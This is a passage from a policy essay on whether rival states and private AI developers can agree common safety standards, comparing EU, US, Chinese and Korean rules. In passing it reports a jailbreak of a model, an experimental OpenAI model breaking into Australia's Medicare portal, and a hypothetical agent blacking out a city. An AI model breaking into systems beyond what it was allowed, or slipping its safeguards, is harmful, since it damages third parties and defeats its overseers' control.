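In the same model, developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their discoveries at once, since nobody could get ahead. But Gan treats catastrophe as a failure of control, so the calculation leaves out people who would misuse the published discoveries. It also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use them too. A common rule within one country would likewise leave its developers with competitors abroad.

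### The case for racing

A supporter of racing can accept all of this and still reject restraint, arguing that the advantage in the model is far larger than 6 and that a state that falls behind loses its security.

The most ambitious version concerns systems that surpass people at nearly everything. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes the goal of US-Chinese competition as "a national strategic advantage that its rivals could not match". A government that believes such an advantage is possible has to treat coming second as a threat to its survival. In the model, raising the advantage from 6 to 12 turns all three cases into prisoner's dilemmas.

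A smaller lead could also bring security. Because a cautious developer had Claude Mythos Preview first, defenders could start repairing the flaws it found before attackers had similar tools. If a criminal group or a hostile army had been first, it could have used the same flaws in attacks. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a similar argument in November 2026. He called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the harm depends on who is ahead, contrary to the model's assumption.

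Restraint might also help the states that care least about safety, because if careful states slow down, a careless one will build the first very powerful system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Senate in 2023 that a pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Safety researchers also learn by experimenting on the most capable models, so a country without such models may learn more slowly how to control them. And a country that is behind can copy published safety research for free, while the leader's advantage in capability may grow by itself once AI helps to build better AI.

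### Replies

The most sustained reply is *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025). Abiri calls the belief that states should drop safety rules to win the race and fix any problems afterwards "Regulation Sacrifice". The belief makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down significantly, and arriving first makes a country safer on balance. In the model, the first two assumptions concern the size of the advantage and the third concerns the harm.

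A country's lead in AI may not last. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a public ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Discoveries spread through published research, open-weight models, theft and staff who change jobs.

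These figures end in early 2025 and cover chatbots and exam questions. A few months' lead may matter more if AI speeds up its own development, or if that is enough time to find and exploit a rival's software flaws. Rapid spread is also a problem for Abiri's own position. If rivals soon match any capability, a state that regulates only its own developers will only briefly delay the danger before it arrives from elsewhere.

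Abiri argues that well-designed rules often don't slow developers down. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator more money and fixed timetables. Britain's financial regulator cut the time to authorisation by 40% for firms in a supervised testing scheme. China has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, despite its reputation as an unregulated rival.

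This is the weakest part of Abiri's argument. Even an efficient drug review takes more than half as long as the whole 18-month period in Gan's scenario. Abiri presents a survey as early evidence about AI regulation, but it asked investors about digital assets. The Chinese example counts against Abiri's argument, because the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, though later models passed within weeks. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be very expensive and concludes that the design of regulation matters more than whether it exists. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the cost of regulation is close to zero.

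Abiri is more convincing on whether arriving first makes a country safer. A country that drops safety rules faces its own developers' mistakes first, and foreign spies or criminals can steal what those developers build. Which country built a system matters little if its developers cannot control it. Fewer rules also mean fewer checks on who can get help with a biological weapon.

Abiri also replies to the point about access to advanced models, arguing that researchers with full access have not fixed the failures of current models, so access alone isn't enough, and that regulation can leave room for research. In 1975, for example, after a voluntary moratorium, biologists agreed at Asilomar in California on containment levels for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The research continued for decades without a recorded public health incident.

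If Abiri is right about all three assumptions, the advantage is small, the harm is large and the leading states are in Case B. They would gain by regulating even if nobody else did, and if they failed to regulate, they would be misjudging their own interests. That may be partly true, but building international policy on it would be risky. Governments act on the payoffs they believe in, so if both believe they are in Case A, they will race even if they are wrong.

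Even if the advantage of getting ahead is large, nearly all of the case for racing is an argument against restraint by one side alone. It gives little reason to oppose restraint by both, since neither would fall behind. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes the two countries' position as an assurance problem, in which restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that they leave aside privacy, censorship and military use and agree only on preventing catastrophe. They would settle on warning signs in advance, such as a jump in how much AI research AI does by itself, and specified work would slow or stop when those signs appeared.

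Wagman expects verification to be imperfect but good enough to make cheating easy to detect and harmful to the cheater. In the model, easy detection helps with Case C and harm to the cheater helps with Case A, so a pact that provided both would not depend on knowing which case the states are in.

Chatham House is much more pessimistic. It argues that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that China cannot accept inspections of its developers' secrets. Serious governance may therefore come only after a crisis, when inaction has become worse for governments than coordination. In the model, a crisis would raise the harm that governments expect and could move them from Case A to Case B. But the crisis itself would do harm, and with some of these dangers the first crisis could be the worst one.

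How much a state gains by leaving its developers free depends on the rule, though both sides of this debate tend to treat all regulation alike. Gan's common rule lengthens development from 18 months to 69, so a state that ignored it while others obeyed would gain an enormous lead. The EU code's usual minimum of 20 working days for a test adds a month at most, and less if developers test while they prepare a release. A duty to report incidents causes almost no delay, and a duty to protect models against theft preserves a lead. Premise 3 is therefore fairly safe for reporting and security, plausible for testing, and doubtful for any rule that seriously slows development.

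### Chip controls in the week of a summit

American policy on AI chips combines rivalry with cooperation. The most capable models need large numbers of advanced chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The United States bans the sale of the best of these chips to China, and openly says it does so to keep its lead.

The Commerce Department has both loosened and tightened the controls. Until January 2026 it presumed that it would refuse licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is below the top tier. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* reports that the department would now decide case by case, under strict conditions. On 31 May, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*, the department confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply companies with headquarters in China even when those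 companies operate elsewhere.

That left a gap, because a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in a third country. On 16 November the department issued a new rule on sales to such data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries must identify who uses their chips. Sellers also face extra licensing requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

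President Trump left for Asia the same day and met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement, and he defended the chip restrictions in the same interview.

Rivals can therefore reach agreements, even in the week when one of them tightens its chip controls. But this agreement required neither country to give up a lead. Neither government is likely to want a machine to start a war on its own, and the agreement placed no limit on private developers. The chip controls do affect the lead, and the United States imposed them alone. They slow Chinese developers while leaving American ones free, which is what a government would want if it accepted premise 2 and rejected premise 3.

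It is unclear how much of a lead the controls protect. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. Abiri points to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which matched a leading OpenAI model in January 2025 using chips that were under export restrictions.

American export controls may also make a common standard harder to negotiate. Abiri notes that the Chinese government's position paper on AI governance warns against any framework that might contain China's progress. After years of American rules meant to contain that progress, Chinese officials have reason to suspect that a safety standard proposed by Washington has the same purpose.

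## What difference it makes that the developers are private

States rarely agree to limit their own power, and the United States and China have more reason than most to refuse. A standard for private developers seems easier to accept because it limits companies instead. Each government wants several things from its companies, and how much easier the standard is to accept depends on what those things are.

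### The case for starting with companies

Governments have a lot of practice at making companies prove that a product is safe. They certify aircraft, inspect drug factories and license banks. Arms control is harder than regulating companies because a state that signs an arms treaty gives up weapons it might need against the other signatories, and it may have to let foreign inspectors into its bases. A rule for civilian AI doesn't restrict the armed forces.

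Governments also have a selfish reason to restrain developers. No government wants a company on its territory to be beyond its authority, especially one that can decide by itself who gets a tool for breaking into computers. A government can have this motive whether or not it worries about AI accidents, so the United States, China and all other governments might share it.

Trager and colleagues give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, the private sector is in the lead. By the figures they cite, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Second, civilian rules are more feasible, because all the leading AI states were already discussing rules for their own companies and an international agreement could build on that work. Third, they expected arms control to be slow and to fail often, and they didn't want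 civilian rules to wait for it.

In their view, civilian rules would eventually help reduce the dangers of military AI too. Armed forces rely on civilian technology and supply chains, so safer commercial models would tend to make military systems safer. Governments could also try out monitoring methods on companies before proposing them for armies.

But this reliance also weakens the case. A limit on how capable a company's models may become also limits what the army can buy from it, whereas strict safety rules for airlines don't weaken a country's air force. Whether a state can restrain its companies without restraining itself therefore depends on the rule. A duty to report incidents has almost no effect on an army's strength, but a cap on capability could reduce it a lot, and governments would probably bargain over a cap much as they bargain over weapons.

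Civilian products can also be hard to identify. Trager and colleagues classify the technology by how people use it, so one model can be both civilian and non-civilian. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable is for the general public and Mythos has some of the safeguards removed. A regulator that tested only Fable would learn little about what a customer could do with Mythos.

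### Four relations between a state and a developer

A government can regulate an AI developer, buy its products, or help it succeed with money, chips or protection from foreign competitors. It can also depend on the developer's tools or knowledge to do something important.

A government's motives lead naturally to a common standard only when it acts as a regulator. As a customer, it wants a product that does what it asks, including things that a safety rule might forbid. As a sponsor, it wants its company to win and dislikes any rule that slows the company down. If it depends on a company that it cannot replace, it hesitates to punish that company.

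In 2026 the US government had all four relationships with the country's leading developers. The chip controls already made it a sponsor. Three other episodes show how it behaved when its motives conflicted.

### The June 2026 export-control order

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals in or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for every customer.

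The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that this had turned up only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every company, nobody could release a new model.

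The government relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Anthropic began to restore access on 1 July. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports what the company had promised in return:

- to look for security risks in the models and deal with them
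- to work with the government on protocols for these and future models
- to tell the US government about any malicious activity

The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

The order looked like safety regulation, but it barred foreign nationals and not Americans. A regulator worried only about safety would hardly have drawn that line, since an American criminal who knew the jailbreak was as dangerous as a foreign one. Part of the reason is probably legal. Export-control law deals with who receives a technology, and the government had no statute for recalling an unsafe model. Just Security points out that a compulsory licensing scheme would need either an existing legal power or a new law from Congress.

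Officials also described their aims as a sponsor would. Fortune (2026) quotes a Commerce Department spokesman who listed American leadership in AI alongside security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a model behaves as its developers or users intend, which is different from serving one country.

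The result for other countries was mixed. A company source told Reuters that Anthropic had added a safeguard against the jailbreak, which would protect people everywhere. But foreign hospitals and banks lost access to both models for nearly three weeks, and American defenders got Mythos back before they did. Anthropic also promised to report malicious activity only to the US government. Even if OpenAI had made the same promise, it would not have had to tell Australia about the Medicare breach a week later.

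Several commentators saw the order as the start of a licensing system. OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request, and said such reviews should not become "the long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took the two cases as proof that a supposedly voluntary testing programme was compulsory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system "arbitrary, post-hoc". Anthropic itself supported a power to block unsafe releases if the process was set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts.

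Another government would find it hard to match an unwritten rule like this one. Common standards need requirements that officials in other countries can read, apply and compare with their own. The June order had no published test that a model could pass or fail.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in the year, the US government had clashed with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred contractors from using Anthropic's AI in their work for the armed forces.

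In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The two designations rest on different laws, so one can remain in force without the other.

The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that can change or switch off its equipment during an operation. But a safety regulator would want the developer to have this ability, because a company that can alter or withdraw a model can stop people from misusing it.

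In this dispute, the private developer wanted more restraint than the state did, contrary to the simple picture of governments restraining reckless companies. A common standard for civilian AI would not have settled the dispute, because it would leave military uses to each state.

### The White House accord

The government's next big step was to ask for promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies accepted four layers of control in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred name for AI): internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the internal controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from getting into other systems in unintended ways. The internal team and the board committee must both make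 sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law, but it creates no new legal duties and has no sanctions. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump said he was leaving the companies to police themselves because outsiders would find such complex models very hard to examine.

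This position reflects dependence, and it is hard to reconcile with the accord, because an outside auditor could hardly do the job without examining the models. Outsiders can examine them, at least to some extent. Before Anthropic released Fable, the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped to test its safeguards.

The signatories and the administration disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interpreted this as a sign that he thought the job was done. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord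 as a step towards self-regulation that left some questions open.

Earlier promises give some reason for doubt. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to let internal and external testers look for dangerous capabilities in their models, and intended these promises to last until regulations covered the same issues. Three years later, Congress had still not agreed on a law, and companies were again promising outside checks. Internal checks are also little use if managers can ignore them. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before its models began breaking into outside systems.

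The four layers could still be used in a common standard, since other governments could require the same audits by law. For now, the auditor reports to the company's own board, and foreign governments have no right to see the findings.

### How China directs its developers

The Chinese state has much firmer formal control over its companies. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes heavy regulation, says the Chinese government has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may say. The security assessments that delayed Baidu's chatbot are part of this system. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values".

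The Chinese state has other ways to direct a developer. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. In 2021, Reuters reported that a state-backed firm had taken a board seat and a 1% stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. A stake that small earns little, so its purpose was presumably influence. A government with such powers can regulate a company, use it and sponsor it at the same time.

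Strong state control over companies doesn't automatically protect foreigners. China's 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public there. They therefore do little about a model that a Chinese company tests internally or supplies only abroad. But China's interest goes beyond censorship, since Chinese developers and laboratories study much the same dangers that worry American and European regulators.

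American critics of government vetting fear that the United States could drift towards the Chinese system. The James Madison Institute argues that if companies need White House approval to earn money from a model, an administration can extract concessions unrelated to safety. The June promises were mostly about security, so they don't show this happening. But the government can reimpose the controls whenever it thinks circumstances have changed, so it has many opportunities to ask for more.

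### Control and safety

A government may put demands on a developer because it wants to control the company or because it wants the company's products to be safe. The two interests are easy to confuse, but other states share only the interest in safety.

If an American AI model is hard to use for attacking computer networks, a French hospital that uses it is safer, and so is every hospital in the United States and China. One country can gain this safety without making another less safe. But if the US government can decide who uses the model, the French and Chinese governments cannot, and they may want that power for themselves or want a model of their own. So governments have more to compete over when they care more about control.

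Governments' selfish motive for restraining companies therefore supports common standards less than it first appears to. Every government wants authority over the developers within its reach, but that doesn't give it a reason to adopt the same rules as its neighbours. The Pentagon's dispute was almost entirely about control, the June order combined control with safety, and the accord was meant to promote safety without much control.

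A government still needs some control over developers to make AI safer. Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers in response to a single letter ordering it to stop serving foreigners, and China can delay a chatbot's release until its regulators are satisfied. States with this much authority could enforce a common standard if they agreed on one. Without that authority, they would have no means of making their developers comply with any standard they signed.

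One way to tell whether a government is interested in safety or control is to ask whether it would accept the same rule if the rule gave it no special power. A government that cares about safety should be content for an independent laboratory to run the tests and for every affected country to see the results, while one that cares mainly about control will insist on running the tests itself and keeping the results secret. Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers, but that risk does not justify hiding the fact that a model failed.

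### What the companies want

Developers have also tried to shape the rules. Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted one body, under American leadership, to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

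They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

By September the companies had a more modest plan. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the authority would set standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had yet settled how it would enforce the standards.

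The companies' plan is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and those who deal with the public have to belong to it. It answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies' plan so far has an industry body but no law to back it, so a developer that disliked a test result could presumably leave.

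Critics of such plans say that companies write rules to suit themselves, and might choose tests that their models already pass or requirements that only a rich company can afford. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warns that even government licensing can become a "competitive moat" around established companies, and prefers standards that practitioners develop from experience. Others think self-regulation is too weak. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center called for legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers, which leads them to make unsafe decisions that harm the public.

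The companies can reasonably reply that any regulator will need their expertise, since, as Trager and colleagues note, a few private organisations have most of the knowledge needed to write standards. Self-interest can also lead companies to support strict rules. A developer that already pays for careful testing wants its competitors to pay too. The same motive may help explain why American industry supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developers also have reason to fear that one company's disaster will turn the public against all of them, as nuclear accidents turned people against the nuclear industry.

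The history of the Standards Authority also counts at least partly against the charge. The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled because a draft White House order lacked support inside the administration. It would be unfair to blame them for the lack of a regulator, though they benefit from it, and they risk little by asking for strict oversight when the government is unlikely to agree. A harder test will come when a standard first bars one of the companies that wrote it from releasing a model.

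American leadership is the larger problem with these plans as a basis for common standards. A single American body might end the patchwork of rules inside the United States, but it would leave out the Chinese developers. Other countries would also have to accept a standard they hadn't helped write, from companies they cannot regulate.

### If governments took over the leading projects

All of this assumes that private companies will stay in the lead. A government that came to see advanced AI as decisive for its security might nationalise the leading projects or move them under military command. The projects' systems would no longer be civilian in Trager and colleagues' sense, and a standard for private developers would not apply to them.

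The standard would still cover much private activity. Companies behind the frontier would keep developing models, and one that was a year behind would reach today's most dangerous capabilities a year from now. Companies would also still publish open-weight models and run data centres, and they might sell access to state-built models to the public. Most criminals and terrorists would get their AI from these companies, so the standard would remain useful against their cyberattacks and biological weapons.

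It would do much less about loss of control. The most capable and least familiar systems would run inside state projects, where the government would be checking its own work. Trager and colleagues warn that military competition can push states into greater risks than competition between companies does. They give the example of the first nuclear test, which went ahead even though scientists on the Manhattan Project believed there was a small chance that it would ignite the atmosphere.

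Nationalisation would also change how other countries interpret an incident. When OpenAI's experimental model broke into the Medicare portal, Australia could treat it as a company's mistake. If the model had belonged to the US government, Australian officials would have had to consider whether an ally had attacked them. To report the incident, the US would have had to admit to another government that its own system was responsible, and governments are much slower to make such admissions than companies are to report a mistake by email.

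States could reduce these gaps by tying the standard to what a system does instead of who owns it. They might, for example, apply the same testing rules to any model that the public can use, including one built by a state. This would also stop a government from exempting a favoured company by taking a share in it. Purely military systems would still fall outside the standard, and states could regulate those only through the kind of arms control that the civilian approach was meant to avoid.

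A government may not need to nationalise an AI developer to control it. In June 2026 the United States got a company to withdraw its two most advanced models without owning any of the company. If governments can direct private developers this easily, they have less reason to nationalise them, and a civilian standard may still cover the leading projects. Those projects may also be privately owned but largely controlled by governments.

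## What national rules already have in common

Premise 4 is that states can agree on what to require of developers. Several jurisdictions have already written their own requirements, mostly without negotiating with each other. If those requirements match, states might be able to adopt a common standard with little negotiation.

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of frontier models, and New York's *S. 8828* rewrote the state's RAISE Act to resemble it. South Korea's AI Framework Act, also translated as the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. China has binding rules for public AI services and a voluntary safety framework from TC260, its national standards committee for cybersecurity. In the US, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial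 Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026.

| Rules | Who is covered | Testing | Incident reporting | Penalties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluations for systemic risks, including adversarial tests | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Binding; the Commission can fine developers since August 2026 |
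| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | No set tests; large developers follow their own published framework | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
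| South Korea's AI Framework Act | Models at or above 10^26 operations that are also state of the art and could have grave, widespread effects | Risk assessment over the whole life cycle | 24 hours, with follow-ups after 7 and 15 days (draft notice) | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000 | Act binding; detailed notice still a draft in August 2026 |
| China's 2023 generative AI rules | Public services in mainland China, whatever the model's size | Security assessment if the service can sway public opinion | Illegal content; no fixed number of hours | Warnings, suspension, fines under other laws | Binding |
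| TC260 safety framework | AI developers, providers and users in general | Recommended | Recommended | None | Voluntary |
| US executive order | Models above a classified level of cyber capability | Government access for up to 30 days | None | None | Voluntary |

The penalties differ widely. For one violation, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could pay up to $600 million in the EU, $1 million in California and about $20,000 in South Korea. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million. South Korea's ministry is generally deferring fines for at least a year, except after serious social harm such as deaths, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

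### One model in six rulebooks

Suppose that this American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell access to it worldwide.

In the EU, the model is twenty times over the threshold at which Article 51 of the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross that threshold, and it can argue that the model is an exception. It must also appoint a representative in the EU, test the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks and protect the model against theft. If it has signed the EU's code of practice, it sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks before release.

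California requires the company to publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

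California law lets each developer choose the tests and decide which results are bad enough to delay a release. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company with a vague framework risks less than one that makes precise promises.

New York's requirements will be nearly the same as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the state replaced its own definition of a large developer with a revenue test. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York still differs in requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, file a disclosure statement at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

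In South Korea, the company must work out whether the model meets all three criteria in the table. If it does, according to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a group independent of the development, business and marketing teams must assess the risks, and the company must update the assessment every quarter. The company submits its documents to the science ministry within three months of finding that the model qualifies. A company of this size that has no office in Korea must also appoint a representative there.

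China's binding rules apply to the service, regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model. Before opening a chatbot to the public in mainland China, the company would have to pass a security assessment. In the main test, described in TC260's 2024 technical requirements, the company samples answers to a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable under Chinese content rules. The authorities can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. The company would probably stay out of the mainland Chinese market, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

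Under a White House order, a company in the United States can ask the federal government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. If the model counts, the company may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order is voluntary in form but builds "significant institutional architecture". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to get two Anthropic models withdrawn.

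### What one set of documents could cover

A company could write one safety plan instead of six. The plan could explain how the company sets danger thresholds, tests its models, secures the weights, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. If it were as detailed as New York requires, it would also meet California's requirements and most of the EU code's criteria for a safety framework. The company would have to add a section on fundamental rights and a quarterly review for South Korea. The same test results could support the EU report and the Californian summary.

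Different deadlines for reporting incidents don't conflict, because a company that reports within 24 hours also meets every longer deadline. It can prepare one report and send it to several authorities.

But a regulator does not have to accept a document just because it is familiar. California has the option of accepting federal incident reports, but not reports made to other governments, such as the EU or New York. South Korea goes further for "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and lending, though not for frontier models. Companies can reuse an EU impact assessment or documents prepared for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, although Eichen notes that the ministry is still working out how to recognise particular frameworks.

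Some duties conflict. China's content rules require models to give certain political answers, and a model that gave the same answers in Paris would mislead users there. The other conflicts come from national security. If the NSA finds a model dangerous, the finding may be classified, so the company could not include it in its report to the EU. The AI Act entitles European officials to examine a model, but an American order like the one of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from using two models, could stop a company from letting them do so.

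The rules also differ in what counts as an incident. Suppose a customer uses the model as an agent, and it breaks into an electricity company's systems and blacks out a city for a day. Nobody is hurt, but the damage comes to $200 million.

- Under South Korea's draft notice, the company would have 24 hours to report serious harm to public safety.
- Under the EU code, it would have 2 days if the blackout counted as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and otherwise 15 days for serious harm to property.
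- In California and New York it would probably not have to report anything, because the damage is below a billion dollars and there are no injuries.

BSA, an association of software companies that includes OpenAI and Microsoft, would like South Korea to move towards the American definition. In *Comments on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), it asks the ministry to limit reports to specific harms such as deaths, serious injuries and major property damage. It argues that companies could end up reporting ordinary errors because the Korean definition also covers violations of fundamental rights, which under the country's constitution include equality, privacy and free expression. It also complains that the draft does not make clear whether the 24 hours start when a company suspects an incident or confirms one.

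The complaint about when the reporting period starts is fair, and New York has addressed it by starting its 72 hours when a company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The narrower definition would be a step backwards for other countries, because it would probably have left the Medicare breach unreported.

### The claim that the major powers are converging

The Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, takes a more hopeful view in *The Essential Convergence*, which it launched in Geneva on 6 July 2026. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) sets out the argument. Governments with very different political systems worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. They are settling on a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27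 operations and on testing before release, and could adopt a reporting deadline of about 72 hours.

According to ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the launch, the group proposes that states keep their own systems but share definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and ways of responding together. The proposal doesn't require identical laws, so some differences in the table don't weaken the group's argument.

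There is good evidence that the rules are converging. New York rewrote its act to match California's within months of passing it. South Korea chose its threshold of 10^26 partly because of the American figure, which came from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. The figure is still in use, although President Trump revoked the order in 2025. But legislators' agreement on a number is weak evidence that it is the right one if they copied it from each other.

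Most governments have not imposed duties covering all four dangers, though they may well worry about all of them. The EU code covers all four. California and New York leave out mass manipulation, and the American executive order deals only with cyber capabilities. The South Korean act refers to effects on life, safety and fundamental rights instead of naming particular threats.

The compute band has a similar problem. It runs from 10^26 to 10^27, so two states could both adopt it and still disagree about the imagined model, which a threshold of 10^26 would cover and a threshold of 10^27 would exempt. The EU's threshold is lower still, at 10^25. GCSP also counts the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by two members of Congress, and reports that TC260's framework has a tier for advanced systems near 10^26. That framework is voluntary, and its 2025 edition grades risks by how capable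 a system is, where people use it and how widely.

GCSP finds the most agreement on testing before release, but the documents it cites as evidence differ widely in authority. The EU's requirement is law, the American framework is voluntary, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is a research institute's own policy, and the UAE's example comes from a company, G42. China does require tests before public release, but they mainly cover what a chatbot says. A Chinese developer whose model could help someone make a nerve agent would have to pass a strict legal test of the model's political content, but testing of its chemical capabilities would be mostly voluntary.

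Only New York sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, and its law was not yet in force when the report came out. California allows 15 days, and the Korean draft allows 24 hours. GCSP also cites California's duty to report stolen weights and loss of control, but the duty applies only if these events kill or injure someone, so a developer might not have to report a theft of weights alone.

The group has probably identified the right subjects for an agreement. Its evidence shows that officials in many countries would understand each other in negotiations on these subjects. This is useful because an AI treaty would otherwise have to start with definitions. The evidence does not show that these countries have already accepted similar obligations. Premise 4 looks fairly strong for published safety plans and incident reports. Governments also agree that models should be tested, but they have hardly begun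 to agree on what a model has to pass.

### Why a compute threshold is a weak anchor

Developers can easily estimate in advance whether they will cross a compute threshold, and small developers can see at once that the law does not apply to them. A numerical threshold also looks easy to copy from one statute to another.

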